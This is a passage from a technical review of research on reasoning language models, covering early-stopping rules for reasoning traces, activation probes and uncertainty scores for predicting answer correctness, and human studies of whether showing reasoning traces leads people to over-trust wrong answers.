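The risk also varies by task. Nguyen and colleagues looked at traces where one stopping rule gave a correct answer and measured how often other rules that stopped later on the same trace gave a wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 1 to 4 percent on the three mathematics sets, about 10 percent on code and TruthfulQA, and 13 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

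One might hope that early stopping would prevent these losses. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that ended the trace once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Their image models gave these average results:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Steps written | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Five steps without a change | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Two steps without a change | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

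Accuracy fell, so the rule did not solve the problem. An agreement rule may stop the model just after it has switched from a right answer to a wrong one that it would later have corrected.

The rise in the harmful rate is harder to interpret. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the trace. Stopping early can't raise that share, because a shortened trace can't contain a correct answer that the full one lacks. But the sum rises from 76.6 percent without a rule to 82.7 percent with the five-step rule. The rates probably come from different traces or different ways of counting, which makes the drop in accuracy the more reliable result.

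### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer, then write a second end-of-thinking marker before giving a normal answer. They tested four models on five mathematics and science problem sets, using DEER and DynaSor to decide when to stop.

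| Model | Answers with a second marker, DEER | Answers with a second marker, DynaSor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The second marker never appeared after traces that the models ended themselves. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, the marker became more common as DEER removed more text, reaching about 40 percent when DEER removed at least 90 percent of the trace.

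The extra text looks like the reasoning that the rule cut. Its length rose with the number of tokens saved (correlation 0.67), and it contained nearly every "Wait" in the answer. On AIME 2024, the same model typically wrote 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it.

This can remove much of the saving. DynaSor shortened the 14-billion-parameter distilled model's trace by 45 percent, but shortened the trace and answer together by only 14 percent. DEER shortened the trace by 22 percent and the total by only 4 percent. These totals appear to leave out the tokens used for checks.

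Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving the inserted marker too little weight. A transformer computes an attention score for each earlier token, which determines how strongly that token influences the next one. They raised the marker's score *s* during the answer:

*s*′ = *s* + α.

With α = 4, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model wrote a second marker less often under DEER, with the rate falling from 16.3 to 3.8 percent, and its average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Raising the score of other tokens did not have this effect, so attention to the marker is probably part of the cause. The change helped less with QwQ-32B, which wrote a second marker in 60 percent of cases even when it skipped the trace. That model may have learned to do this in training.

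A host can get a similar result without changing the attention scores. When the software added a phrase announcing the answer just before the marker, the rate fell to 0.1 percent, answers averaged 444 tokens and accuracy rose slightly. With the second marker blocked, the model still went on reasoning, answers became longer and accuracy fell by about four points.

But when the stop comes at a bad point, a model that keeps reasoning anyway sometimes reaches a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. On the MATH-500 questions where the model had kept reasoning, the change in attention lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 79.8 percent.

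In the comparison of the ten rules, Nguyen and colleagues limited the answer after a forced stop to 2,048 tokens, so a model that continued for 4,674 tokens, as in the AIME example, would have been cut off before finishing. Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of its earliest stops, more often than any other model, and it also had the largest loss with DEER in mathematics and science. The limit may explain part of that loss, but it is unlikely to explain the 5.1-point loss for gpt-oss-20b, which almost never continued reasoning.

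### Correct answers with less support

Stopping early can leave a correct answer with an incomplete derivation. Nguyen and colleagues had a separate model score, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning trace supported the answer. For gpt-oss-20b's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, the average score was 85.2 with full reasoning and 66.3 with DEER. On TruthfulQA, all four stopping rules they examined lowered the score by about 10 points or more for each of the four models they scored.

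Some traces were weak even before they were shortened, and better stopping rules can't fix those weaknesses. Among low-scoring outputs with full reasoning, the judge found too little derivation in 36 percent and a contradiction with the final answer in 49 percent.

PUMA may avoid some of the damage, because it stops the reasoning only once it starts to repeat itself. In a test by Min and colleagues, PUMA's traces scored slightly higher than full traces for justification (54.8 against 51.8) and slightly lower for completeness (64.8 against 67.6). Nguyen and colleagues did not include PUMA in this part of their comparison, and the two groups used different judges and scoring instructions, so their scores can't be compared directly.

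For a user who only needs the number, a thinner derivation costs nothing. It matters to a reviewer who intends to check the steps.

### Addition and late carries

Addition is a simple case where an early answer can look nearly complete and still change. Adding 2,746 and 5,255 column by column without carrying gives 7,991. The correct sum is 8,001, because the carry from the ones column changes every other digit in turn. A model forced to answer before it has worked through the carries may give a plausible number that it would have corrected with more reasoning.

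*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The model wrote its working in the visible answer instead of a separate trace. The final version kept completing more answers and getting more right as the token limit increased towards 2,048, particularly for longer numbers. Dalton concludes that the model needs to write longer text to get some of the sums right.

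This is a reason to be cautious about tight token limits, but it is weaker evidence about forced answers. A response that ran out of tokens counted as a failure, even if the model could have given the right sum when forced to answer. We therefore can't tell from the curves when the answer became stable.

The same study gives another reason to interpret early internal signals cautiously. Probes could detect the carries in the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Yet when Dalton altered the activations to reverse a carry, the answer did not reliably change as expected. A probe can therefore detect information early that the model may not have used to settle its answer.

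### Tasks and models for which the claim holds

The evidence that the end of a trace can be cut without losing correct answers is strongest for moderately difficult mathematics problems with short answers. On MATH-500, Min and colleagues report that PUMA lost at most one point of accuracy with each of three models and saved 16 to 39 percent of the tokens. DEER lost at most 1.8 points and saved 23 to 40 percent. Models also rarely abandon a correct answer later on such problems, so a cautious rule that stops somewhat late carries little risk.

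For graduate-level science, competition problems and code, whether stopping early loses correct answers depends more on the combination of model and stopping rule, and a deployer should expect some loss until a test shows otherwise. For factual questions like those in TruthfulQA, there is little reason to stop partway. Stopping early still looks promising for tool selection, but none of these independent tests covered that task.

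Model size is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost by stopping early. In tests by Koh and colleagues, DEER lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.6 for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model and only 0.6 for Qwen3-14B. QwQ-32B lost no accuracy, but this may be because it continued reasoning after a third of its forced stops, rather than because it is larger. DynaSor lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 10.2 points, far more than DEER did.

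No independent comparison this broad covers the largest current models. A company hosting one of them can test a stopping rule on the sample of traces it lets run to the end, counting the correct answers the rule loses separately from the wrong answers it avoids. The model needs a generous token limit for its answer after each forced stop, or the test will count continued reasoning as a wrong answer.

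## Do the signals measure the answer, or only the question and the next words?

A deployer can measure the harm from a stopping rule by counting the correct answers it loses. The score behind the rule, or behind a flag, is harder to judge because a high AUROC doesn't show what the score depends on. It may depend on how hard the question is, which word the model is about to write, or how long the trace has become, and any of these can be mistaken for evidence about the answer itself.

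### Hard questions and bad traces

Researchers usually compute AUROC over answers to many different questions. Suppose a model answers the ticket question and the round-table question ten times each, and for each question a probe gives all ten traces the same doubt score.

| Question | Right traces | Wrong traces | Doubt score for each trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Round table | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

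The 9 wrong traces and 11 right ones make 99 pairs. The probe orders 72 pairs correctly, because in those pairs the wrong trace is about the round table and the right one is about the ticket. It orders 2 incorrectly, and the other 25 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.85, although the probe has no information about any particular trace. If we compare only traces on the same question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

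He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, made this comparison with real probes. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered each question 32 times. A linear probe read the activations about 15 percent of the way through each trace and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The within-question score is

WQ-AUC = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_q [ (1 / *P*_q*N*_q) Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**[*s*(*x*⁺_q,i) > *s*(*x*⁻_q,j)] ],

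where *Q* contains the questions with at least one right and one wrong trace, *P*_q and *N*_q are the numbers of right and wrong traces for question *q*, and *s* is the probe's score for a right trace *x*⁺ or a wrong trace *x*⁻. In words, it is the chance that the probe prefers a right trace to a wrong one on the same question, averaged over questions.

| Average of four models | AUROC across questions | AUROC within one question |
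|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These probes had evidently learned mostly about the questions. The one clear exception was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

The activations may still have contained information about the trace despite the low scores. Training on pooled answers rewards a probe for recognizing how hard a question is, so the probe may never learn subtler differences between traces. The 32 traces also may not have diverged much by 15 percent of the way through.

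He and colleagues also compared a more flexible probe with forced answers at the same points in GSM8K traces. Near the start, the probe predicted correctness well for both models they tested, but almost none of the 128 forced answers at each point were right, so the probe was not detecting an answer that the model could already give. The probe's AUROC fell and then rose again as the trace went on. He and colleagues suggest this may be because information about the question fades before information about the answer builds up.

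### Errors predicted from the first few tokens

These results change how one should read reports that errors are predictable almost immediately. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports such a result for the first 300 tokens, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an even earlier signal. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens, which is enough for an opening such as "Okay, so I" but not for any mathematics.

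David interprets this as the model assessing its own chance of success. The mix of easy and hard problems could explain much of this more simply. Half of the 1,500 competition problems came from the two easiest of five levels and half from the two hardest. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy half and 32.1 percent of the hard half. With those success rates, a score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77.

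The probe detected something beyond this split, since its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. But problems within each half also vary in difficulty, and the model answered each one only once, so we can't tell from the data whether the probe would distinguish a good trace from a bad one on the same problem. The model was also limited to 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit, so the probe may have partly predicted whether the model could finish within it.

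### When recognizing hard questions is enough

A flagging score that only recognizes hard questions can still help a reviewer with limited time. In the two-question example, holding back all ten round-table answers would catch eight of the nine errors and delay two correct answers.

The benefit depends on the mix of questions, however. If a service receives both simple and very hard questions, its AUROC may be close to the published one. If nearly all its questions are equally hard, the AUROC will be closer to the within-question figure. If the signal comes entirely from the question, the deployer could compute it before the model starts reasoning and send hard questions straight to a stronger model.

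Recognizing a question's difficulty doesn't help to choose among several traces on that question. In the example, a random choice among the ten round-table traces has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the probe can't improve on that. There was a similar failure when He and colleagues used an ordinary correctness probe to choose the best of 32 traces. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the answers chosen this way were right 36.0 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for a single ordinary run.

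Stopping rules have a similar problem, because a question's difficulty doesn't change while the model works on it. A probe that measured only difficulty would give about the same reading at token 600 as at token 1,600. With a fixed threshold, it would stop easy questions at the first check and never stop hard ones. Such a rule might save tokens, but it wouldn't detect when the answer settles.

A probe can do better if its training removes differences between questions. The method that He and colleagues propose, PAIR, does this in three steps:

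1. Sample 32 traces per question and divide each into reasoning steps.
2. Assign the steps to a fixed number of phases according to how far through the trace they come. With five phases, the steps of a three-step trace go to phases 1, 3 and 5.
3. For each phase, train a linear score *s* to rank right traces above wrong ones on the same question. For each such pair of activations *h*⁺ and *h*⁻, the loss is −log σ(*s*(*h*⁺) − *s*(*h*⁻)).

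A probe can't reduce this loss by recognizing the question, because both traces in a pair answer the same one. For the last phase, the within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 and averaged 0.80. Llama's accuracy on MATH was 46.6 percent when PAIR chose among the 32 traces.

The activations therefore contain information about individual traces, but the best readings come just before the conclusion, when the model has already written most of the trace. These readings could help a deployer choose among finished traces, but using them to decide when to stop the model would save few tokens. On MATH, a simpler probe that read the activations immediately before the answer matched PAIR's 46.6 percent. A deployer would also want to compare PAIR with a majority vote over the same 32 answers.

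The early part of a trace can affect the outcome even if a probe can't yet predict the outcome. When He and colleagues pushed Llama's activations in the direction associated with correct traces during the first of five phases, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.3 to 83.3 percent. Doing the same in either of the last two phases had no effect.

### The next word and the final answer

Probes that predict the final answer, rather than its correctness, can mislead in another way. In the ticket example, just before the model writes "100" at step 2, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that number. A probe may therefore predict 100 even if the model hasn't settled on it as the final answer.

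Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training one small probe to predict the next candidate answer the model would mention and another of the same kind to predict its final answer. They used artificial puzzles with several named candidates and read the activations one token before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when the right answer had not yet appeared in the text. The models wrote their reasoning in the visible response, with separate thinking turned off, and the researchers kept only responses that ended with the right answer.

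For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966 but the final answer with only 0.221. Guessing would score 0.234 and 0.186. (Guessing is slightly easier for the next candidate because it is always a wrong one here, which leaves one fewer option.) The emission gap compares the two after subtracting the guessing rates:

Δ = [Acc(next) − guess(next)] − [Acc(final) − guess(final)].

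The gap here is about 0.70, compared with 0.575 for Llama 3.1 8B. In these puzzles, the activations just before a candidate's name could be used to predict the next word but contained almost no information about the eventual choice.

The probe for the final answer became accurate only just before the model wrote the answer. Its accuracy was 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. A developer who tested the probe only at that last position could easily conclude that it detects decisions.

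An exploratory experiment by Han and colleagues points the same way. They took the activations from just before the model mentioned one candidate and inserted them just before it would have mentioned another. The model then named the candidate that matched the inserted activations in 70 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the activations came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. The change in the next name is largely expected, since these activations determine the next word, but the rarity of changed answers shows that the model can mention a different candidate next and still reach the same conclusion.

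A probe may also miss information that is present. Han and colleagues tested for this by adding an artificial signal to the activations that encoded the right answer. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.317, so it could detect a fairly weak signal of that form. It might still miss an answer that the model represents differently.

### A case where the final answer dominates

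Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with thinking turned on, and used probes that combined activations from the whole trace so far. At positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.63, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 0.23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the final answer was readable at 0.40 above the baseline.

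This fits the results in *Reasoning Theater*, where the successful probe also combined activations from many tokens. Probes may therefore be more likely to measure the answer, rather than the next word, when they combine many positions instead of reading one. But the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between the two settings. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors but failed because some of the probes did not train reliably.

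Deployers need to test an answer probe at points where the model is about to name an option it will later reject, because a stopping rule could end the trace there with the wrong answer.

When Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, the probe for the final answer still predicted the model's own choice 79.8 percent of the time and the correct option only 11.5 percent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found the same with a measure that needs no probe. They compared the probabilities that Qwen3-4B assigned to "yes" and "no" while it worked on simple arithmetic questions:

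δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no).

The preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the task and wording. On one task, the model was right 84 percent of the time, but its settled preference always matched its verdict, including when the verdict was wrong.

### Length in place of uncertainty

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, so a score that rises with trace length can rank answers well without measuring uncertainty. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on three reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters. The median trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the test set.

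To remove the effect of length, they sorted answers into ten groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows several of the signals they compared. Their own signal, U-Lens, combines the average entropy of the trace with a measure of how closely the activations at the end-of-thinking marker match words of doubt rather than certainty.

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
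|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR (five extra passes through the model) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

TokUR makes small random changes to the model's parameters and measures how much its predictions vary. It looked slightly better than counting tokens, but much of its apparent predictive ability disappeared when the answers were of similar length. The predictive ability of plain average entropy, which needs no extra passes, barely changed.

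Whether this matters to a deployer depends on how they will use the score. Length is a legitimate warning sign, so a service that flags answers from ordinary traffic benefits from the full performance shown in the middle column. For Magistral, one of the three models, the token count was a better flag than U-Lens (0.68 against 0.66). The right column matters more to a deployer who already uses the token count and wants to know what another signal would add.

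Trace length can also change for reasons other than the question. A stopping rule or a new effort setting can shorten traces without making the answers more reliable. A flag based on length would then need a new threshold, and it might also become worse at ranking answers by reliability.

A padding test shows how length alone can change an uncertainty score. Braun and colleagues took 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and replaced Gemma 4's reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). They checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same at every length. A good uncertainty score should hardly change, because the counting adds no information about the answer.

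Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens, including TokUR, kept rising as the padding grew. Scores that average it fell, because each predictable number lowered the average. The part of U-Lens based on the end-of-thinking marker changed modestly and then levelled off. But the full U-Lens score multiplies that part by average entropy, which the padding lowered, so this test doesn't show that the full score is stable.

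Real traces contain a milder form of padding when a model repeats the same check many times after settling on an answer. The repeated sentences are predictable, so they could lower the average entropy and make the answer look more reliable than it is. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a host could test for it by computing the average with and without the repeated steps.

### Uncertainty in the answer text

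Dilution may also help explain why the answer's entropy predicted errors slightly better than the trace's in *Know What You Know*. That comparison used 1,000 problems with eight traces each. The measure is the average surprise of the *T* tokens that the model wrote:

*H̃* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

computed separately for the trace and for the text after the end-of-thinking marker. A trace includes abandoned attempts and routine phrases, whereas the answer contains mostly what the model is prepared to return.

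The evidence for this advantage is limited. The comparison is a small part of a paper about training and covers only one model family. The check for length consists of scatter plots, in which wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty than right ones of similar length. The paper doesn't report a length-matched AUROC. Its eight traces per problem would have allowed a within-question comparison, but it doesn't report one.

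*When Thinking Hurts* reports the opposite pattern in models that answer questions about images, so a deployer should measure both. This takes little extra work for a host that already records token probabilities. If a provider hides the trace but returns token probabilities for the answer, its customers can still use the answer-side measure.

### New tasks, new prompts and new models

Braun and colleagues also tested how well probes carry over to new kinds of question. They trained several probes on 256 labeled answers from one test set, used another 256 to choose their settings, and applied them unchanged to three other sets. The sets covered general knowledge, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level questions and trivia. These are the averages for the three models, before matching for length:

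| Signal | AUROC on the training set's own kind of question | AUROC on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Mass-mean probe | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The mass-mean probe, the simplest of the three, subtracts the average activations of right answers from those of wrong answers and scores new answers by how far they lie in that direction. It was the least accurate on familiar questions, but its accuracy fell much less on new ones. U-Lens, which isn't fitted to labels, averaged 0.71 over the same four sets. A deployer with many labeled answers from its own traffic might reasonably choose one of the more accurate probes, but a service whose questions change often would do better with a simpler signal.

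Even a change in wording can make a probe less accurate. In their yes-or-no tests, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate δ from the activations. Within one prompt format, the estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.93 to 0.96. They were less accurate when a probe was applied to a format it had not seen, particularly when the instructions and line labels changed. A probe trained on several formats together still worked well, so the information was present in each format, but the model represented it somewhat differently.

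Less is known about moving a signal from one model to another. He and colleagues trained separate probes for each model, and Braun and colleagues rebuilt U-Lens for each of theirs. Their results show that a method can work on several models, but not that a finished probe or threshold will work on a new one. A probe generally can't run on a model whose activations have a different size. If a host updates a model without changing the activation size, the old probe will still run, which is more dangerous because no error will warn that its output may be unreliable.

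### Checks to demand of a signal

Before relying on a signal, a deployer should ask its developer for the following results, or produce them on a sample of the service's own questions:

- The AUROC within questions, if the signal will choose among traces. A host could run 300 questions eight times each and keep those with both right and wrong answers. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong can't contribute to this measure.
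- The AUROC of a score that uses only the question, such as a probe on the activations just before the trace begins. If the trace-based signal is no better, the deployer can make the decision before paying for the trace.
- The AUROC of the token count alone, and that of the signal among answers of similar length. A signal that needs extra passes should clearly improve on a count that costs nothing.
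- For an answer probe, its accuracy just before the model names an option that it later rejects, alongside the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the next option. The developer should also show that both probes trained properly, because a probe that fails to train says nothing about what the activations contain.
- For a stopping signal, readings at several points in the same trace, compared with the forced answers there. A score that is high from the first token may reflect only an easy question.
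- Results on a type of question and a prompt format that the developer did not use for training or for choosing the threshold.

The deployer should repeat the relevant checks after any change to the model, the prompt, the effort setting or the stopping rule. For flagging, it also helps to count how many wrong answers would still pass the chosen threshold.

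## Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

A deployer can test a warning signal on labeled answers before relying on it. People who read traces need testing too, because careful-looking reasoning may persuade them to accept a wrong answer. People also over-trust AI outside the laboratory. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to look for overreliance in short descriptions of 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. All three found it in 147 of them (11 percent). This count is rough and doesn't show whether anyone had read the model's reasoning. To measure the effect of the reasoning itself, researchers have to show it to some people and withhold it from others.

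### Exam problems with half of the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the most direct test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow a solution but could rarely produce one. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

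One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answer with one addition: R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments using only the question and the answer, so they contained none of R1's reasoning.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | Judgments that were correct |
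|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

People who saw the trace accepted 64.5 percent of all answers, compared with 57.3 percent for people who saw only the answer. The increase came from accepting more right answers.

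The trace did not help people reject wrong answers, on either of the two sets of figures in the paper. The share of wrong answers rejected can be calculated from accuracy because half of the answers were right, which makes accuracy the average of that share and the share of right answers accepted. The trace group therefore rejected 2 × 60.5 − 75.0 = 46.0 percent of wrong answers, and the answer-only group rejected 2 × 53.1 − 60.4 = 45.8 percent. Another table has slightly different figures (76.0 and 60.9 percent of right answers accepted, with accuracies of 60.4 and 53.8 percent), which give 44.8 and 46.7 percent.

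Palod and colleagues make two claims about traces that their own results don't support. They describe traces as "persuasive but not informative" and write that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. This description fits the one-sided argument better, since people who read it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The paper's introduction also claims that traces significantly increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, over the answer-only baseline. That share was lower with the trace (41.9 percent) than without it (47.3 percent).

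The case for traces is also weak, because the study is small. Palod and colleagues tested each display only against the arguments for and against, so they never tested the trace against the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent suggests that the 15-point difference on right answers is probably real, but the 7-point difference in accuracy could be chance. For wrong answers, the margin of error is about ±14 points, so the trace could still have a sizeable effect in either direction.

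Two differences in how people judged the answers were statistically significant. Readers of both arguments judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (*p* = 0.032), and readers of the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than readers of both (*p* = 0.017). With 12 such comparisons, one significant result could well arise by chance. Readers of the trace and readers of both arguments did not differ significantly in how many wrong answers they accepted (*p* = 0.139).

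People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the trace and with the two arguments, but they accepted answers more readily with the trace. Which is better depends on how often the model is right. If the same rates held for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, people would judge 72 percent of its answers correctly with the trace and 66 percent with both arguments, whereas accepting every answer would be correct 90 percent of the time. Readers who can't check the work are therefore most useful as judges where errors are common, for instance among answers that a score has already flagged.

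Participants also said whether the material helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5 percent of traces and 83.0 percent of one-sided arguments, although only the traces came from the model's own work on the problem. They accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they didn't. Their judgments were correct 55.8 percent of the time with helpful traces and 66.7 percent with unhelpful ones. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace seems to have worked as a warning, much as length and hedging do in automatic scores.

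### Missing steps and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning in response to a prompt, so it was an ordinary explanation, much tidier than a reasoning model's trace. The researchers left some explanations unchanged and altered the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or making up a detail.

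| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors even when the reasoning had none. Compared with that baseline, a missing step raised the share of people who reported an error by 24 percentage points, and a contradiction raised it by more than 50. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

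People who agreed more with the verdict also tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82). Park and colleagues caution that this doesn't show agreement made people less attentive. Participants also answered the question about errors first, so anyone who had just reported an error had an obvious reason to give low ratings afterwards. Trust averaged below the midpoint of the scale even for clean reasoning. More worryingly, people who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who had read clean reasoning (3.23).

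Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error. The reporting rate was 40.5 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

The result for missing steps matters to anyone who shows users a shortened trace. Suppose a stopping rule ends the ticket trace after step 3, when the forced answer is 80. The reader sees that the price rises to 100 euros, that it then falls by the same percentage, and that the two changes may cancel, so 80 euros looks like the natural conclusion. The trace contains no contradiction to notice, because it ended before the step that would have corrected the mistake. Park and colleagues didn't test traces that end early, and readers may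 find a sudden ending easier to spot than a gap in the middle. Because the host's software stops the trace, the interface can show readers where it was cut off.

A second model can also look for missing steps, but how well it does depends on its instructions. In the same study, a model that was asked a general question about errors found 31 percent of the omissions. When it was also given definitions of the error types, it found 79 percent. In both cases it raised false alarms on 20 percent of clean explanations. When the researchers told it to look specifically for omissions, it found 90 percent, but the false alarms rose to 50 percent.

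### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

A doctor who has examined a patient, or a manager who has met a job candidate, may know things that a model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after they see a model's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and the model had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality, and the researchers told them that the model didn't have it.

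Participants made a decision, saw the model's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a single line of argument, and a third saw three lines of argument that reached the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement when only the person had the personality rating | Accuracy gained from the personality rating, in points |
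|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

People who saw the reasoning deferred to the model about four points more often in the second half, when they had good reason to overrule it. Shortening the reasoning did not help. Asking people to decide alone first did not prevent the effect either, although designers often recommend it as a safeguard against over-trust.

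The smaller gains in accuracy should be interpreted cautiously. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, when following the model was sensible, so participants who saw it had less left to gain in the second. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, which is far too fast for close reading. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who watch a model reason than about people who check its steps.

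### Experts at work

The participants in those experiments were not specialists, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians. They answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The model's answers came with citations, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. When they judged that at least one source did, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they judged that none did. But they also resisted wrong advice less often, 35 percent of the time compared with 92 percent.

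Physicians were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when they thought the sources supported it. They rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. Even so, their medical training did not protect them from accepting a wrong answer that looked well supported. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

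None of these physicians read a full reasoning trace, and doctors might not do so in practice, partly because traces are long. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word trace takes 20 minutes to read. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers withheld the traces from primary-care doctors, largely because the doctors would not have had time to read them before seeing the patient. The researchers also doubt that the traces would have improved diagnoses, since neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with diagnostic accuracy. That finding is a reason to test trace-based scores separately for medicine, but a doctor reading a trace might still find a factual mistake that these scores miss.

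Physicians want to see what an answer is based on. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that their scepticism often arose because they couldn't see how the model had gathered evidence for its diagnosis. A list of the findings and test results behind the diagnosis would address this more directly than thousands of words of reasoning, and a doctor can compare the list with the patient's record.

### Summaries, uncertainty displays and trace viewers

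A summary is the obvious substitute for a full trace that is too long. In the exam study, people who read summaries judged 57.5 percent of the answers correctly, a rate between those of the answer-only and trace groups, but the groups were too small to rank reliably. Summaries did worst among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. These people judged 51.8 percent of the answers correctly with the summary, 61.7 percent with the trace and 64.0 percent with both arguments.

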